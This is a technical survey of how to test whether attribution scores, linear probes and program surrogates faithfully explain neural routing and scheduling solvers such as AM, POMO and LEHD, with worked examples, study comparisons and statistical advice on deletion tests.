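# Testing whether explanations of learned combinatorial optimisation policies are faithful

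## How learned solvers decide, and what a faithful explanation of them is

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best arrangement among a finite but very large number of possible ones, such as the order in which a van visits its stops or a workshop runs its jobs. Neural combinatorial optimisation uses a neural network for part of that search. After training on many example problems, the network, now called the policy, builds solutions to new ones quickly, without hand-written search rules. An instance is one concrete problem, such as 50 customers with positions, demands and delivery times, and a step is one choice the policy makes while it builds a solution.

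According to *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), dispatchers need explanations of a solver's routes to diagnose odd ones, check them against business rules, decide whether to accept a recommendation, and compare solvers. Researchers mostly offer two kinds of explanation. Attribution scores rate how much each input contributed to a decision. Probes are simple models that predict a property, such as the distance between two customers, from the network's internal activations. Either kind can sound right and still be wrong about the network. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the decision.

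### The problems

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest closed tour that visits each of n points exactly once. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, vehicles leave a depot, serve customers with known demands and return. Each customer belongs to one route, and the total demand on a route may not exceed the vehicle's capacity. Variants add time windows (a customer accepts service only between two times), distance limits, customers who hand over goods instead of receiving them, or open routes on which the vehicle need not return. In the related orienteering problem, a single vehicle with a limit on its total travel collects as much prize as it can from the customers it visits.

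In job-shop scheduling, each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and the solver orders the operations so that the last job finishes as early as possible. In the flexible version, the solver also chooses a machine for each operation from those eligible.

No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the optimal solution to every large instance of these problems in practical time. Researchers therefore judge a solver by its optimality gap, the percentage by which its solution is worse than the best known one. For example, a tour of length 105 has a gap of 5% if the best known tour has length 100.

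### One step of a constructive policy

*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced the Attention Model (AM), the policy that many later routing solvers copy. Its encoder runs once per instance, and its decoder runs once per step.

For the travelling salesman problem, the encoder receives each point as two coordinates. A linear map turns them into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. Three attention layers then update each embedding using a weighted average over all points, with weights that the network computes from the embeddings. The order of the points in the input file does not affect each point's embedding. The encoder also averages the final embeddings into a single vector that summarises the whole instance.

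At each step the decoder assembles a context from that summary, the embedding of the last point visited and the embedding of the first point, to which the tour must return. (At the very first step learned placeholders stand in for the two points.) One more attention operation turns the context into a query vector q. The decoder compares q with a key vector kⱼ for each candidate j:

uⱼ = 10 · tanh(q·kⱼ / √d) if the rules permit j, and uⱼ = −∞ if they do not,

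where d is the length of the vectors. The numbers uⱼ are the logits. The tanh function keeps every permitted logit between −10 and 10, and the −∞ is the mask, which in the travelling salesman problem removes the points already visited. A softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ).

Suppose four customers remain. Three have logits 4, 2 and 1, and the fourth is masked. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0. The margin is the logit of the chosen option minus that of the best alternative. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2, so the first customer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second.

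A greedy policy takes the most probable candidate. A sampling policy draws one at random according to the probabilities. *EGAM* (2026), a paper on a later attention model for routing, describes the usual practice as sampling in training, so that the network explores, and either greedy choice or sampling in testing. In testing, greedy choice gives one solution, while sampling gives several but takes more computation. After each choice, the context and the mask change and the decoder runs again.

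Kool and colleagues trained AM by reinforcement learning. The policy samples a tour, and the training rule compares its length with that of a greedy tour from the best earlier version of the network. If the sampled tour is shorter, its choices become more probable. The training signal depends only on tour length, not on why a customer should come next, and two networks can reach the same tour lengths by choosing customers for different reasons.

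### Where the computation happens

*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) kept most of this architecture and changed the training. For each instance, the policy builds N tours from N different starting points, and the training rule compares each tour with the average of all N. POMO's encoder has six attention layers and AM's has three, according to *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller differences. AM chooses its own starting point, while POMO begins from a prescribed one. POMO sums the vectors for the first and current points, while AM places them side by side with the instance summary.

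AM and POMO both have a heavy encoder and a light decoder. The encoder computes all the embeddings before the first step, and they then stay fixed. After 60 of 100 customers have been visited, each remaining customer still has the embedding that the encoder computed with all 100 present.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, turned the proportions round. Their network, LEHD, has one attention layer in the encoder and six in the decoder. At every step the decoder receives the embeddings of the current point, the point where the tour has to end and the unvisited points, and it re-computes all of them through its six layers. A linear map then turns each candidate's final vector straight into a logit, with no query and key. Points already visited drop out of the decoder's input altogether, except for the two that define the state. (Luo and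 colleagues call the current point the "starting node". Askari and colleagues use "start node" for the first point of the tour, which is also where it ends.)

A decoder this large makes reinforcement learning impractical, because that method must build a complete solution before it can compute a reward, which takes a lot of memory. Luo and colleagues instead train on solved instances. Any stretch of an optimal tour is itself an optimal path between its two ends, so they cut random stretches out of optimal tours and train the network to predict the next point of each stretch.

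Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems*, studied what limits light-decoder solvers on large instances. They took a POMO network trained on 100-customer instances and trained it further on larger ones. Adjusting only the decoder worked less well than letting the encoder change. Giving the decoder more capacity, however, considerably improved performance on large instances, and they suspect that the standard decoder is too simple.

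Which activations an evaluator should examine depends on the architecture. In AM and POMO, most of what the network computes about a customer is in that customer's embedding from the start, and the vehicle's later moves don't change it. LEHD computes the relevant activations at each step, so an evaluator has to record them at the step being explained.

### Hard-mask and recourse decoders

The mask has little effect on a solver's choices in the travelling salesman problem, but it can have a large effect when the problem includes capacities and time windows. Afifi compares two ways of setting the mask.

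A hard-mask decoder blocks every choice that would break a constraint. If a vehicle has 3 units of capacity left and a customer wants 5, the decoder sets that customer's logit to −∞, whatever the network computed. A recourse decoder blocks only customers already visited. In training, the policy may pick the customer who wants 5 units, which subtracts a recourse cost from its reward. The decoder also receives the remaining capacity, time slack and recourse cost as inputs at each step so that the policy can learn to avoid such choices.

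The difference affects what there is to explain. Under a hard mask, the policy passes over the customer who wants 5 units because of a line of code that a programmer wrote, whereas under recourse the reason lies in the trained network. Zhang and colleagues also worry that a network that always stays within capacity may hold no usable information about capacity, because the mask enforces the limit. The mask also affects what happens when an evaluator deletes inputs.

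### Attribution scores

An attribution starts from a single number F that the network computes at that step. F can be the logit of the chosen option, the logarithm of its probability, or its margin over the runner-up. The scores depend on this choice. For example, an input that raises the logits of the chosen option and the runner-up by the same amount gets a large score if F is the logit and zero if F is the margin.

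Write x for the list of input numbers and xᵢ for one of them, say the demand of customer 12. The gradient score is

∂F/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly. It depends on units: record a deadline in minutes where it was in hours, and its gradient shrinks sixtyfold although nothing about the decision has changed. Gradient times input,

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ,

removes that dependence, since the number grows by the factor by which its gradient shrinks. The price is that an input equal to zero always scores zero, so a time window that opens at time 0 can never count.

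Both scores use the slope of F at the actual input, and there the slope can be misleadingly small. The tanh in AM's decoder is nearly flat close to 10. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). DeepLIFT, published the same year by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje, also needs a reference input but takes no average. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. Then it works backwards from the difference in F, layer by layer, dividing it among the units below according to how much their differences contributed.

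A toy example with one input shows the effect of the flat region. Let F = 10 · tanh(x), with x = 2.65 and a baseline of 0. Then F is 9.90 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

- The gradient is 0.20.
- Gradient times input is 0.52.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give 9.90, the whole change in F.

The last two have to agree when there is only one input, but they can differ in a deep network with hundreds of inputs. The baseline is also a problem for both, because no set of numbers in a routing instance means "no customer here". Even coordinates of (0, 0) place a customer at a location.

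An instance with 50 customers and six numbers for each produces 300 scores at every step, which nobody will read. Afifi condenses them. With g(i, f) for the score of feature f at customer i, and N customers:

- the score of customer i is the sum of |g(i, f)| over its features;
- the score of feature f is the average of |g(i, f)| over the customers;
- the score of a constraint family, a group of features such as those for time windows, is the sum of the scores of its features.

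Suppose two customers have three features each: demand, window opening and window closing. The first customer's scores are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and the second's are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Summing the absolute values over features gives the customers 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging them over customers gives the features 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The capacity family contains only demand and scores 0.3, while the time-window family scores 0.4. Time windows rank higher because their family adds up two features, although neither scores higher than demand. Taking absolute values also hides direction. The two window-closing scores would cancel if they were added with their signs.

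A second paper by the same author, Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, adds up gradient times input within each family k, with the logarithm of the chosen option's probability as F, and multiplies the total by a weight:

Λₖ = λₖ · Σ |xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ|, summed over the inputs in family k.

If every weight λₖ is 1, the score is plain gradient times input, grouped by family. The main version takes the weights from a linear relaxation of the problem, which allows yes-or-no choices to take fractional values. Each constraint in the relaxation has a dual value, the rate at which the optimal objective changes as the constraint is loosened slightly, and λₖ is the average size of the dual values in the family. These weights are computed from the instance without using the policy, so experiments are needed to test whether the weighted score describes the policy any better than the unweighted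 one.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property y from an activation vector h by

ŷ = w·h + b.

The researcher freezes the policy, runs it on many instances for which y is known, fits the weights w and the constant b, and checks the predictions on held-out instances. The usual measure for a quantity such as distance is R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no property, the measure is often AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

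Zhang and colleagues give their probes the embeddings of two points and set four tasks. The first is to predict the distance between the points. The second is to tell an edge of the optimal tour from the edge that a nearest-neighbour rule would take. Some instances have several optimal tours, which could make these labels wrong, so they re-solve the instance twice, once with the nearest-neighbour edge forced in and once with the optimal edge forbidden, and check that the tour gets longer both times. The third and fourth tasks, for vehicle routing, are to predict the sum of two customers' demands and whether the two share a route in a near-optimal solution.

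For some tasks, Zhang and colleagues also give the probe the element-by-element product of the two embeddings, to imitate how attention multiplies vectors. These products let the probe recover part of the distance between points a and b from their raw coordinates, because the squared distance is |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b, and a·b is a sum of such products. They also inspect the size and statistical significance of the weights w to find which of the 128 dimensions carry a property, a method they call coefficient significance probing.

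Askari and colleagues instead probe for the policy's own later choices, whether or not those are optimal. At each step, a linear function scores every unvisited point, and training raises the score of the point the policy picks two, three or more steps later. A successful probe of any of these kinds shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the policy uses it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

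In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished between plausible and faithful explanations of systems that process language. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

An attribution for AM that gives a high score to a customer the vehicle has already visited is implausible but may well be faithful. A dispatcher would dismiss it, and Kool and colleagues note that, in the travelling salesman problem, the positions of points visited earlier (other than the first and last) are irrelevant to the rest of the tour. But AM computes its embeddings with every customer present and never updates them, so a visited customer's position still affects the later logits.

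The opposite case, a plausible explanation that is false, is more dangerous because nobody objects to it. Suppose a vehicle can go next to customer P, 3 km away with a deadline of 10:00, or to customer Q, 5 km away with a deadline of 11:00. A policy that always goes to the nearest customer and a policy that always goes to the customer with the earliest deadline both choose P. A dispatcher would accept the explanation "It chose P because the deadline was close", but it is false of the first policy, which considers only distance.

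Solution quality cannot show which reason is the true one. The two policies take the same step on this instance, and if nearness and urgency go together in most of the test instances, their optimality gaps will also be close. The gap depends only on the solution, so attaching a different explanation to the same policy, even a random one, would not change it. A poor solution does not make an explanation wrong either, since "it went to the nearest customer" can be an exact account of a bad decision. Telling the two policies apart requires an experiment that runs the policy on an instance in which Q has the earlier deadline.

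Explanations of different parts of the network also need separate checks. Afifi points out that an encoder may represent a constraint clearly while the decoder does not use it. In that case, an accurate probe of the encoder would not explain the decision.

### Four studies of learned solvers

Most of the evidence on how such explanations fare for learned solvers comes from four studies, published between October 2025 and September 2026.

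| Study | Problem | Size | Policies | Training runs | Explanations | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 | Travelling salesman; capacitated vehicle routing; smaller checks on asymmetric distances and job-shop scheduling | Probes at 20, 100 and 200 points (tours) and 20 and 100 (vehicle routing); ablations up to 1,000 | AM, POMO, LEHD | Probe evaluation repeated 10 times; LEHD also retrained at four regularisation strengths | Linear probes and their coefficients | Comparison with the embeddings before any attention layer; zeroing chosen dimensions; keeping only two |
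| Afifi, May 2026 | Vehicle routing with time windows; orienteering; flexible job-shop scheduling | 50 customers; 20 nodes; 10 jobs on 5 machines | Attention-based encoder and decoder; a matrix-attention version for scheduling | Three seeds per problem | Gradient times input by constraint family, with and without weights; small sets of nodes that suffice for the choice | Agreement with counterfactual edits that keep the instance valid; masking all other nodes under random noise |
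| Afifi, July 2026 | Vehicle routing with any mix of capacity, time windows, distance limit, backhauls and open routes | 50 customers; a check at 100 | Three encoders (attention, graph, graph with mixture of experts), each with a hard-mask and a recourse decoder | Three seeds per combination; four for the stability test; one at 100 customers | Gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT; attribution of the margin; linear probes | Perturbing top-ranked nodes; randomised weights; agreement across seeds; counterfactual edits; pushing activations along a direction |
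| Askari and colleagues, September 2026 | Travelling salesman; capacitated vehicle routing | 20 to 1,000 points; most interventions at 100 | AM, POMO, LEHD | Released checkpoints, plus versions retrained on clustered instances | Probes for future choices; geometric descriptions of the tours | Steering, patching and mean ablation of activations; moving future points |

A seed is the random starting point of a training run, so networks with different seeds are retrained copies of one design. The graph encoders in the July study have connections between nodes built into their structure. A mixture of experts is a layer that sends different inputs through different sub-networks.

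Zhang and colleagues and Askari and colleagues study the same three architectures, so their findings are directly relevant to each other. Afifi's policies have other designs, so a result about them needs a further test before it can be applied to LEHD. Only the July study varies the decoder while holding the encoder fixed, so it is the main source on how hard masks affect explanations. It reports no direct comparison with AM, POMO or LEHD, though its attention encoder is derived from AM.

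The studies also run their policies differently. Askari and colleagues have each policy build a single greedy solution. They switch off extras such as POMO's rotated copies of the instance and LEHD's repeated rebuilding of parts of a tour, because these would obscure what the network itself does. Afifi's May study also uses greedy decoding, but starts from 50 different customers for vehicle routing with time windows.

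## Fixing the claim and choosing the decisions to test

The explanation "the policy chose customer P because its deadline was close" can mean several things. It can mean that P's deadline affected the choice, or that the network's activations encode the deadline, whether or not the network uses it. It can also mean that the network ranks customers by deadline, or only that it makes the same choices as a program that does. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so an evaluator has to decide which one to test before choosing an experiment.

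### Five claims and the test each one needs

| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An input affected the choice | P's deadline raised P's score | Change or remove the deadline, run the step again, and see whether the choice or the margin changes |
| Information is present inside | P's embedding contains its deadline | Train a probe and compare it with control probes |
| Information is used | The decoder relies on the deadline in P's embedding | Change that part of the activations and leave the input alone |
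| The network computes a certain rule | The network ranks customers by deadline | Find the rule's intermediate quantities in the activations, change them, and check that the choice moves as the rule predicts |
| A readable model behaves like the network | An earliest-deadline program picks the same customers | Run both on new states and count how often they agree |

Showing that an input affected a choice does not show how. With a hard-mask decoder, an earlier deadline can change the choice through the mask alone, even if deadlines have no effect on the network's output. The claim that the deadline affected the choice is then true of the solver as a whole, but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the network had learned.

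A network can also behave like a rule without computing it. For example, a program that compares distances always picks the same nearest customer as one that compares squared distances. The evaluator can't tell from any number of choices which of the two a network computes, and has to look for the intermediate numbers in its activations.

This matters most for surrogates, which are simpler models that researchers train to imitate a network (the teacher) so that people can read them instead of the network. A surrogate's explanations are plain rules, which are easy to mistake for the network's own.

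### A readable copy of POMO and LEHD

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds surrogates for POMO and LEHD on the travelling salesman problem and capacitated vehicle routing. Each surrogate has a bank of short programs and a router that sets each program's weight at each step.

A program gives every remaining candidate a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One program in the bank for POMO on 100 cities computes

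score = −(distance from the current city) + α · (distance from the candidate to its nearest other unvisited city),

where α rises from 1.5 at the start of the tour to 3.5 at the end. Halfway through, α is 2.5. Suppose city A is 0.10 away and has a neighbour at 0.04, while city B is 0.14 away and its nearest neighbour is at 0.12. A scores −0.10 + 0.10 = 0, and B scores −0.14 + 0.30 = 0.16. The program ranks B higher because B is isolated and would be expensive to come back for.

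The router is a neural network. It gives program m a weight wₘ that depends on the state, and the weights add up to 1. If Vₘ(a) is the probability that program m gives to candidate a, the surrogate's probability is

π(a) = Σₘ wₘ · Vₘ(a).

If two programs have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and give city A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the surrogate gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the surrogate's, a measure that is zero when the two are identical. Gradient descent adjusts the router, and a large language model rewrites the programs. The language model receives states in which a heavily weighted program ranks the wrong candidate first, writes a diagnosis and revises the code. When progress stalls, the method adds programs for states that every existing program gets wrong and drops programs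 whose removal barely raises the loss. The final banks hold 14 programs for POMO on 100 cities, 11 for LEHD on 100 cities and 20 for POMO on vehicle routing with 50 customers.

The language model might base its programs on what it has read about POMO and LEHD instead of on the training data. When Duan and colleagues repeated two of the runs with the teachers' names and all background about them removed from the prompts, the surrogates' costs hardly changed. The language model has still learned a great deal about routing heuristics in general, which may be why the programs read so sensibly.

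### How closely the copy matches

Agreement is the share of steps at which the teacher and surrogate rank the same candidate first. Extra cost is how much more the surrogate's solutions cost than the teacher's.

| Teacher and problem | Agreement | Extra cost, greedy | Extra cost, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, 50 cities | 94.8% | 3.02% | 0.03% |
| POMO, 100 cities | 94.1% | 3.79% | 0.07% |
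| LEHD, 100 cities | 94.7% | 2.57% | 0.34% |
| POMO, 50 customers | 85.8% | 2.88% | 1.13% |
| POMO, 100 customers | 86.5% | 3.94% | 1.25% |
| LEHD, 100 customers | 85.1% | 3.53% | 2.16% |

In all six settings the surrogates beat five other readable models, including decision trees and single programs written by coding agents. But a simple rule that anyone could write without looking at POMO could achieve most of the 94% agreement. Duan and colleagues note that always going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83% of the decisions in the good tours they analysed, and the five rival models score between 83% and 87% on the travelling salesman problem.

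If the 83% figure also holds for POMO's own tours, the remaining 17% of steps are the ones that need explaining. The surrogate for 100 cities disagrees with POMO at 5.9% of all steps. In the worst case, all of these disagreements fall within the 17%, so agreement on those steps is only 1 − 5.9/17 ≈ 65%. An evaluator should ask for the agreement rate on those steps separately.

Duan and colleagues measured agreement on states that the teacher reached. The surrogate starts each step from the teacher's partial tour, so one wrong choice doesn't lead to others. When the surrogate builds a whole tour by itself, its errors carry over to later steps, and the greedy costs include their effect. The costs after search are weaker evidence of a match, because search also improves the tours of poor surrogates. For POMO, search means building tours from many starting points and keeping the best, which lowers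 the decision tree's extra cost on 100 cities from 20.05% to 8.31%.

Different sets of rules can also match a policy closely. In a separate experiment, Duan and colleagues limited each program to two features, such as the distance to the current city and the distance to the start. A bank of eight such programs for POMO, with 51 statements in total, had an excess tour length of 0.58% after search, compared with 0.03% for an unrestricted bank of 537 statements. Both banks come close to POMO's tour lengths, but a reader would learn different rules from them.

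### What the knockouts test

To test whether the programs drive the surrogate's choices, Duan and colleagues removed each program in the states where it had the largest weight and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. In the two-program example above, removing the program with weight 0.7 leaves city A with a probability of 0.2, so the surrogate switches to another city.

| Surrogate of | Choice changes without the top program | Choice changes without a random other program |
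|---|---|---|
| POMO, travelling salesman | 94.3% | 0.6% |
| LEHD, travelling salesman | 98.1% | 0.2% |
| POMO, vehicle routing | 65.2% | 0.5% |

The result held for 44 of the 45 programs. The exception gives nearly equal probabilities to all customers, so removing it changes little. This is good evidence that when the router puts most weight on a rule, that rule determines what the surrogate does.

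The result is not evidence about POMO or LEHD, because neither network was part of the test and neither contains programs to remove. If POMO were replaced with a different network that made the same choices during training, the surrogate and every number in the table would be the same. Duan and colleagues also say that their method explains the teacher's behaviour but does not establish its internal reasoning.

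They also ran a test that involved the teacher, in this case LEHD. They moved the chosen city closer to its nearest unvisited neighbour, which makes it less isolated, without changing its distance from the current city. As a control, they moved it equally far in the opposite direction. The surrogate's preference for the city was weaker after the first move than after the control in 71% of states, and LEHD's was weaker in 76%. So LEHD responds to isolation in the predicted direction, at least in the states they tested. They had selected states where the teacher and surrogate already agreed and where the isolation programs accounted for most of the surrogate's preference.

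The same kind of test gave weaker results for POMO on vehicle routing. One program favours customers with a lot of unserved demand around them. When Duan and colleagues shifted demand away from the chosen customer's surroundings, the surrogate's preference moved as predicted in 97% of states and its top choice changed in 43%. For POMO, the figures were 56% and 10%. Saying that a customer was chosen because demand around it was dense therefore explains the surrogate's choices faithfully but POMO's poorly.

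The gap between the two widens on larger instances. On 500 cities, a size outside the training range, POMO's greedy tours average 22.19 in length and the surrogate's average 18.95, which is 14.6% shorter. On vehicle routing with 500 customers, the surrogate's routes are 12.8% shorter. A model that computed what POMO computes would also produce long routes on these instances, so the shorter routes count against the surrogate as an explanation, although they are an advantage for routing, as Duan and colleagues present them. Whatever makes POMO's tours so long at 500 cities is missing from the programs, so reading them cannot reveal it. LEHD's surrogate stays closer to its teacher, with tours 4.9% longer at 500 cities.

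The surrogate is also not fully readable, because its router is a neural network whose workings Duan and colleagues don't claim to interpret. The surrogate's performance depends heavily on this router. With a fixed bank of 14 programs, the extra greedy cost was 16.3% with a one-layer router and 9.6% with a six-layer one.

Another option is to learn the policy as a program from the start, without a teacher. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) do this for job-shop scheduling in *Scheduling That Speaks*. Their program uses if-else statements to choose among five standard dispatching rules, such as "shortest processing time first". Each condition is a weighted sum of five quantities, for example the share of machines that are free. Local search finds the program's structure, and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights, using the results of earlier trials to choose each new one. The program can still be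 hard to follow, but it describes the policy exactly because it is the policy. The programs of Duan and colleagues would also describe the policy exactly if a company ran the surrogate in place of POMO, though the router would remain opaque. An evaluator should therefore find out which model produces the routes.

### Which steps to test

Many steps don't help distinguish a good explanation from a bad one because the move is forced. Only one option is feasible, so the policy takes it whatever the network computes. In his July study, Afifi found a feasible alternative at 74 to 76% of steps with hard-mask decoders and at 81 to 86% with recourse decoders, so between 14 and 26% of steps were forced.

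Leaving forced moves in lowers every flip rate, and by different amounts for different decoders. Suppose a test flips 60% of the free choices under both decoders and none of the forced moves. If 75% of the steps are free under the hard mask and 85% under recourse, the overall flip rates are 45% and 51%. The explanations are equally good, and the six-point difference comes entirely from the mix of steps. (An edit that changes what the mask allows can flip a forced move too, which is a reason to count such cases separately.)

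Near-certain choices are almost as uninformative. Duan and colleagues told the language model that LEHD puts about 95% of the probability on its first choice and 4.5% on its second. Askari and colleagues likewise found that most steps offer only one plausible next point. An explanation may correctly name an input that matters, yet changing that input won't overturn a choice with such a wide margin. For one experiment, in which they moved the points that a route would visit later, Askari and colleagues therefore kept only the steps where the second choice had a probability above 0.20.

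That filter sets an upper limit on the margin. If the second choice has more than 0.20, the first has less than 0.80, so the first is less than four times as probable and the margin is below ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The filter sets no lower limit, and near-ties cause the opposite trouble. Suppose an irrelevant change to the input shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only two candidates matter:

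| Margin | Probability of the second choice | Chance that the irrelevant change flips the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.05 | practically none |

At a margin of 0.1, an attribution that ranked the inputs at random would appear to find decisive inputs 42% of the time. An evaluator can also set a minimum margin, or report results separately for small, medium and large margins, with a random control in each group.

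Afifi reports average margins of about 2 logits and concludes that many decisions are close calls. They are not close under the filter of Askari and colleagues, because a margin of 2 gives the second choice a probability of at most 0.12. His figures are also inconsistent. He reports margins of 8.5 to 9.9 in log-probability for the same comparison, but within one softmax the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A margin of 9 would make the first choice about 8,000 times as probable as the second, while a margin of 2 would make it about 7 times as probable. Afifi doesn't explain the discrepancy, but he may have recorded the logits before a final rescaling. Until this is resolved, it is safer to compute margins from the probabilities the policy uses than to assume that his policies face many close calls.

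Another filter removes the steps where the policy goes to the nearest point. Askari and colleagues use it to check that their probes detect more than nearness. It suits any claim that a policy does something more sophisticated than choosing the nearest point.

The tested steps should also come from all parts of the solution. When Askari and colleagues moved later points of a route, the effect on LEHD's current choice grew as the tour progressed, while in POMO it stayed about the same. A sample of only early steps would have understated the difference between the two networks.

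Any filter limits the conclusion to the steps that pass it. Contested steps may be a small part of what the policy does, so a report that gives their flip rate should also give the share of steps that passed. The filter should use only the unmodified policy's probabilities, because choosing steps after seeing which ones flipped would guarantee a good result.

### What to fix before the first run

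The policy has to be competent on the test instances. Otherwise, an explanation may look clear only because the policy has collapsed into crude behaviour. Afifi checked competence across 16 problem variants. His hard-mask policies had average gaps of 1.39 to 1.82%, and his recourse policies 2.78 to 2.91%, about the level of some published solvers.

A policy that performs well at one problem size can perform badly at another. Askari and colleagues measured a gap of 0.85% for POMO on 100 uniformly scattered cities and 34% on 500. In vehicle routing, its gap was 3% with 100 customers, 302% with 1,000 and 66% with only 20. LEHD's gap on uniformly scattered cities rose only from 0.57% to 1.62% between 100 and 500 cities. An evaluator therefore has to check the policy's competence on the same sizes and layouts as the test uses. An evaluator may still want to explain a failing policy, but the result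 then describes how the policy fails rather than how it normally works.

The decoding mode matters because a flip is a change from a definite choice. If the policy from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, samples its choices, two runs of the same step on the same instance will differ 27% of the time, and a careless test would count these differences as flips. Greedy decoding avoids this problem. Restarting each test from the same partial solution also helps, because once a change has altered one choice, the later steps start from different states and are no longer directly comparable.

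The pass threshold should specify how large an effect has to be, not only that it differs from zero. In the demand test on POMO, the average effect on POMO's preference was positive, with a 95% interval well above zero. The explanation therefore passes if the threshold is "an effect above zero" but fails if it is "the predicted direction in at least 75% of states", so someone who picks the threshold after seeing the data can choose the result.

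Controls provide a baseline for comparison, and each one rules out a different alternative explanation. Removing a random program shows how often any removal would flip the choice. Moving a city equally far in a harmless direction shows the effect of movement alone. For attributions, Afifi repeats the test on a network with random weights to see how much of the result remains when the network has learned nothing. For interventions on activations, Askari and colleagues compare their chosen direction with random ones of the same size.

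The steps of one solution are not independent, because they share the same customers, each choice determines the state for the next, and in AM and POMO they also share the same embeddings. Treating them as separate observations in the statistical analysis makes the results look more precise than they are.

Suppose a test covers 128 instances with 50 steps each, or 6,400 steps, and half of the choices flip. Treating the steps as independent gives a 95% interval of 50% ± 1.2 points. If flips within an instance have a modest correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. This leaves the equivalent of about 1,085 independent steps and widens the interval to ± 3.0 points. A two-point difference between two explanations could therefore look reliable if the correlation is ignored, even though it could easily be due to chance.

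Nobody needs to know the correlation in advance, because resampling by instance takes care of it:

1. Draw 128 instances at random from the 128, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the eligible steps of each drawn instance and compute the difference between the test and its control.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

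Duan and colleagues compute their intervals this way. POMO builds several tours for the same instance, so those tours belong in the same draw. The evaluator should also decide beforehand whether to weight every step or every instance equally, because a filter may leave thirty steps in one instance and two in another.

Resampling instances supports conclusions about only one trained network. A conclusion about a design, such as "recourse decoders are easier to explain", has to hold across retrained copies, so the unit of analysis is the training run. Three seeds therefore give three observations, even if each contributes thousands of steps.

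## Removing the inputs that an attribution ranks highest

If an attribution correctly identifies the inputs that most influence a decision, removing those inputs should change the decision more than removing others. The deletion test checks this using only the trained policy and a way to edit its input.

### The deletion test step by step

The test handles one step of one solution at a time. A node is a customer or the depot.

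1. Run the greedy policy on the instance x up to the step, and record its choice a and the probability p(a | x).
2. Compute the attribution for a, and add up the absolute scores of each node's features to get one score per node.
3. Replace the features of the k nodes with the highest scores by a neutral value. Call the edited instance x₋ₖ.
4. Run the encoder and decoder on x₋ₖ from the same partial solution, and record the new choice and the new probability of a.

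Over T tested steps, the two usual measures are

flip@k = (number of steps at which the choice on x₋ₖ differs from a) / T,

Δlogp@k = (1/T) · Σ [ln p(a | x) − ln p(a | x₋ₖ)].

If a deletion lowers the probability of the chosen customer from 0.84 to 0.30 and every other customer stays below 0.30, the choice does not change, but its log-probability drops by ln(0.84/0.30) ≈ 1.03. Measuring the drop in log-probability therefore reveals effects too small to change the choice.

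### Results for six routing policies

In his July study, Afifi perturbed the nodes that gradient scores ranked highest for each of six policies, on instances with 50 customers. UniMP is his graph encoder, and MoE is the same encoder with a mixture of experts.

| Encoder and decoder | flip@1 | flip@3 | flip@5 | Δlogp@1 | Δlogp@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, hard mask | 47.1% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 6.37 | 4.56 |
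| Attention, recourse | 47.4% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 6.00 | 3.62 |
| UniMP, hard mask | 46.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 7.28 | 5.29 |
| UniMP, recourse | 51.8% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 8.01 | 5.40 |
| MoE, hard mask | 46.3% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 7.15 | 5.27 |
| MoE, recourse | 48.7% | 49.7% | 52.7% | 7.41 | 4.93 |

Perturbing one node changes the choice at 46 to 52% of steps. Perturbing four more adds only about four percentage points on average.

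Forced moves explain part of this plateau. About a quarter of the steps under the hard mask have no feasible alternative, so the flip rate cannot exceed about 75% unless the edit changes the mask. Forced moves also affect the comparison between decoders. The three recourse policies average a flip@1 of 49.3%, against 46.7% for the hard-mask policies. If forced moves never flip, these figures correspond to about 59% of the free steps under recourse and 62% under the hard mask, which reverses the order.

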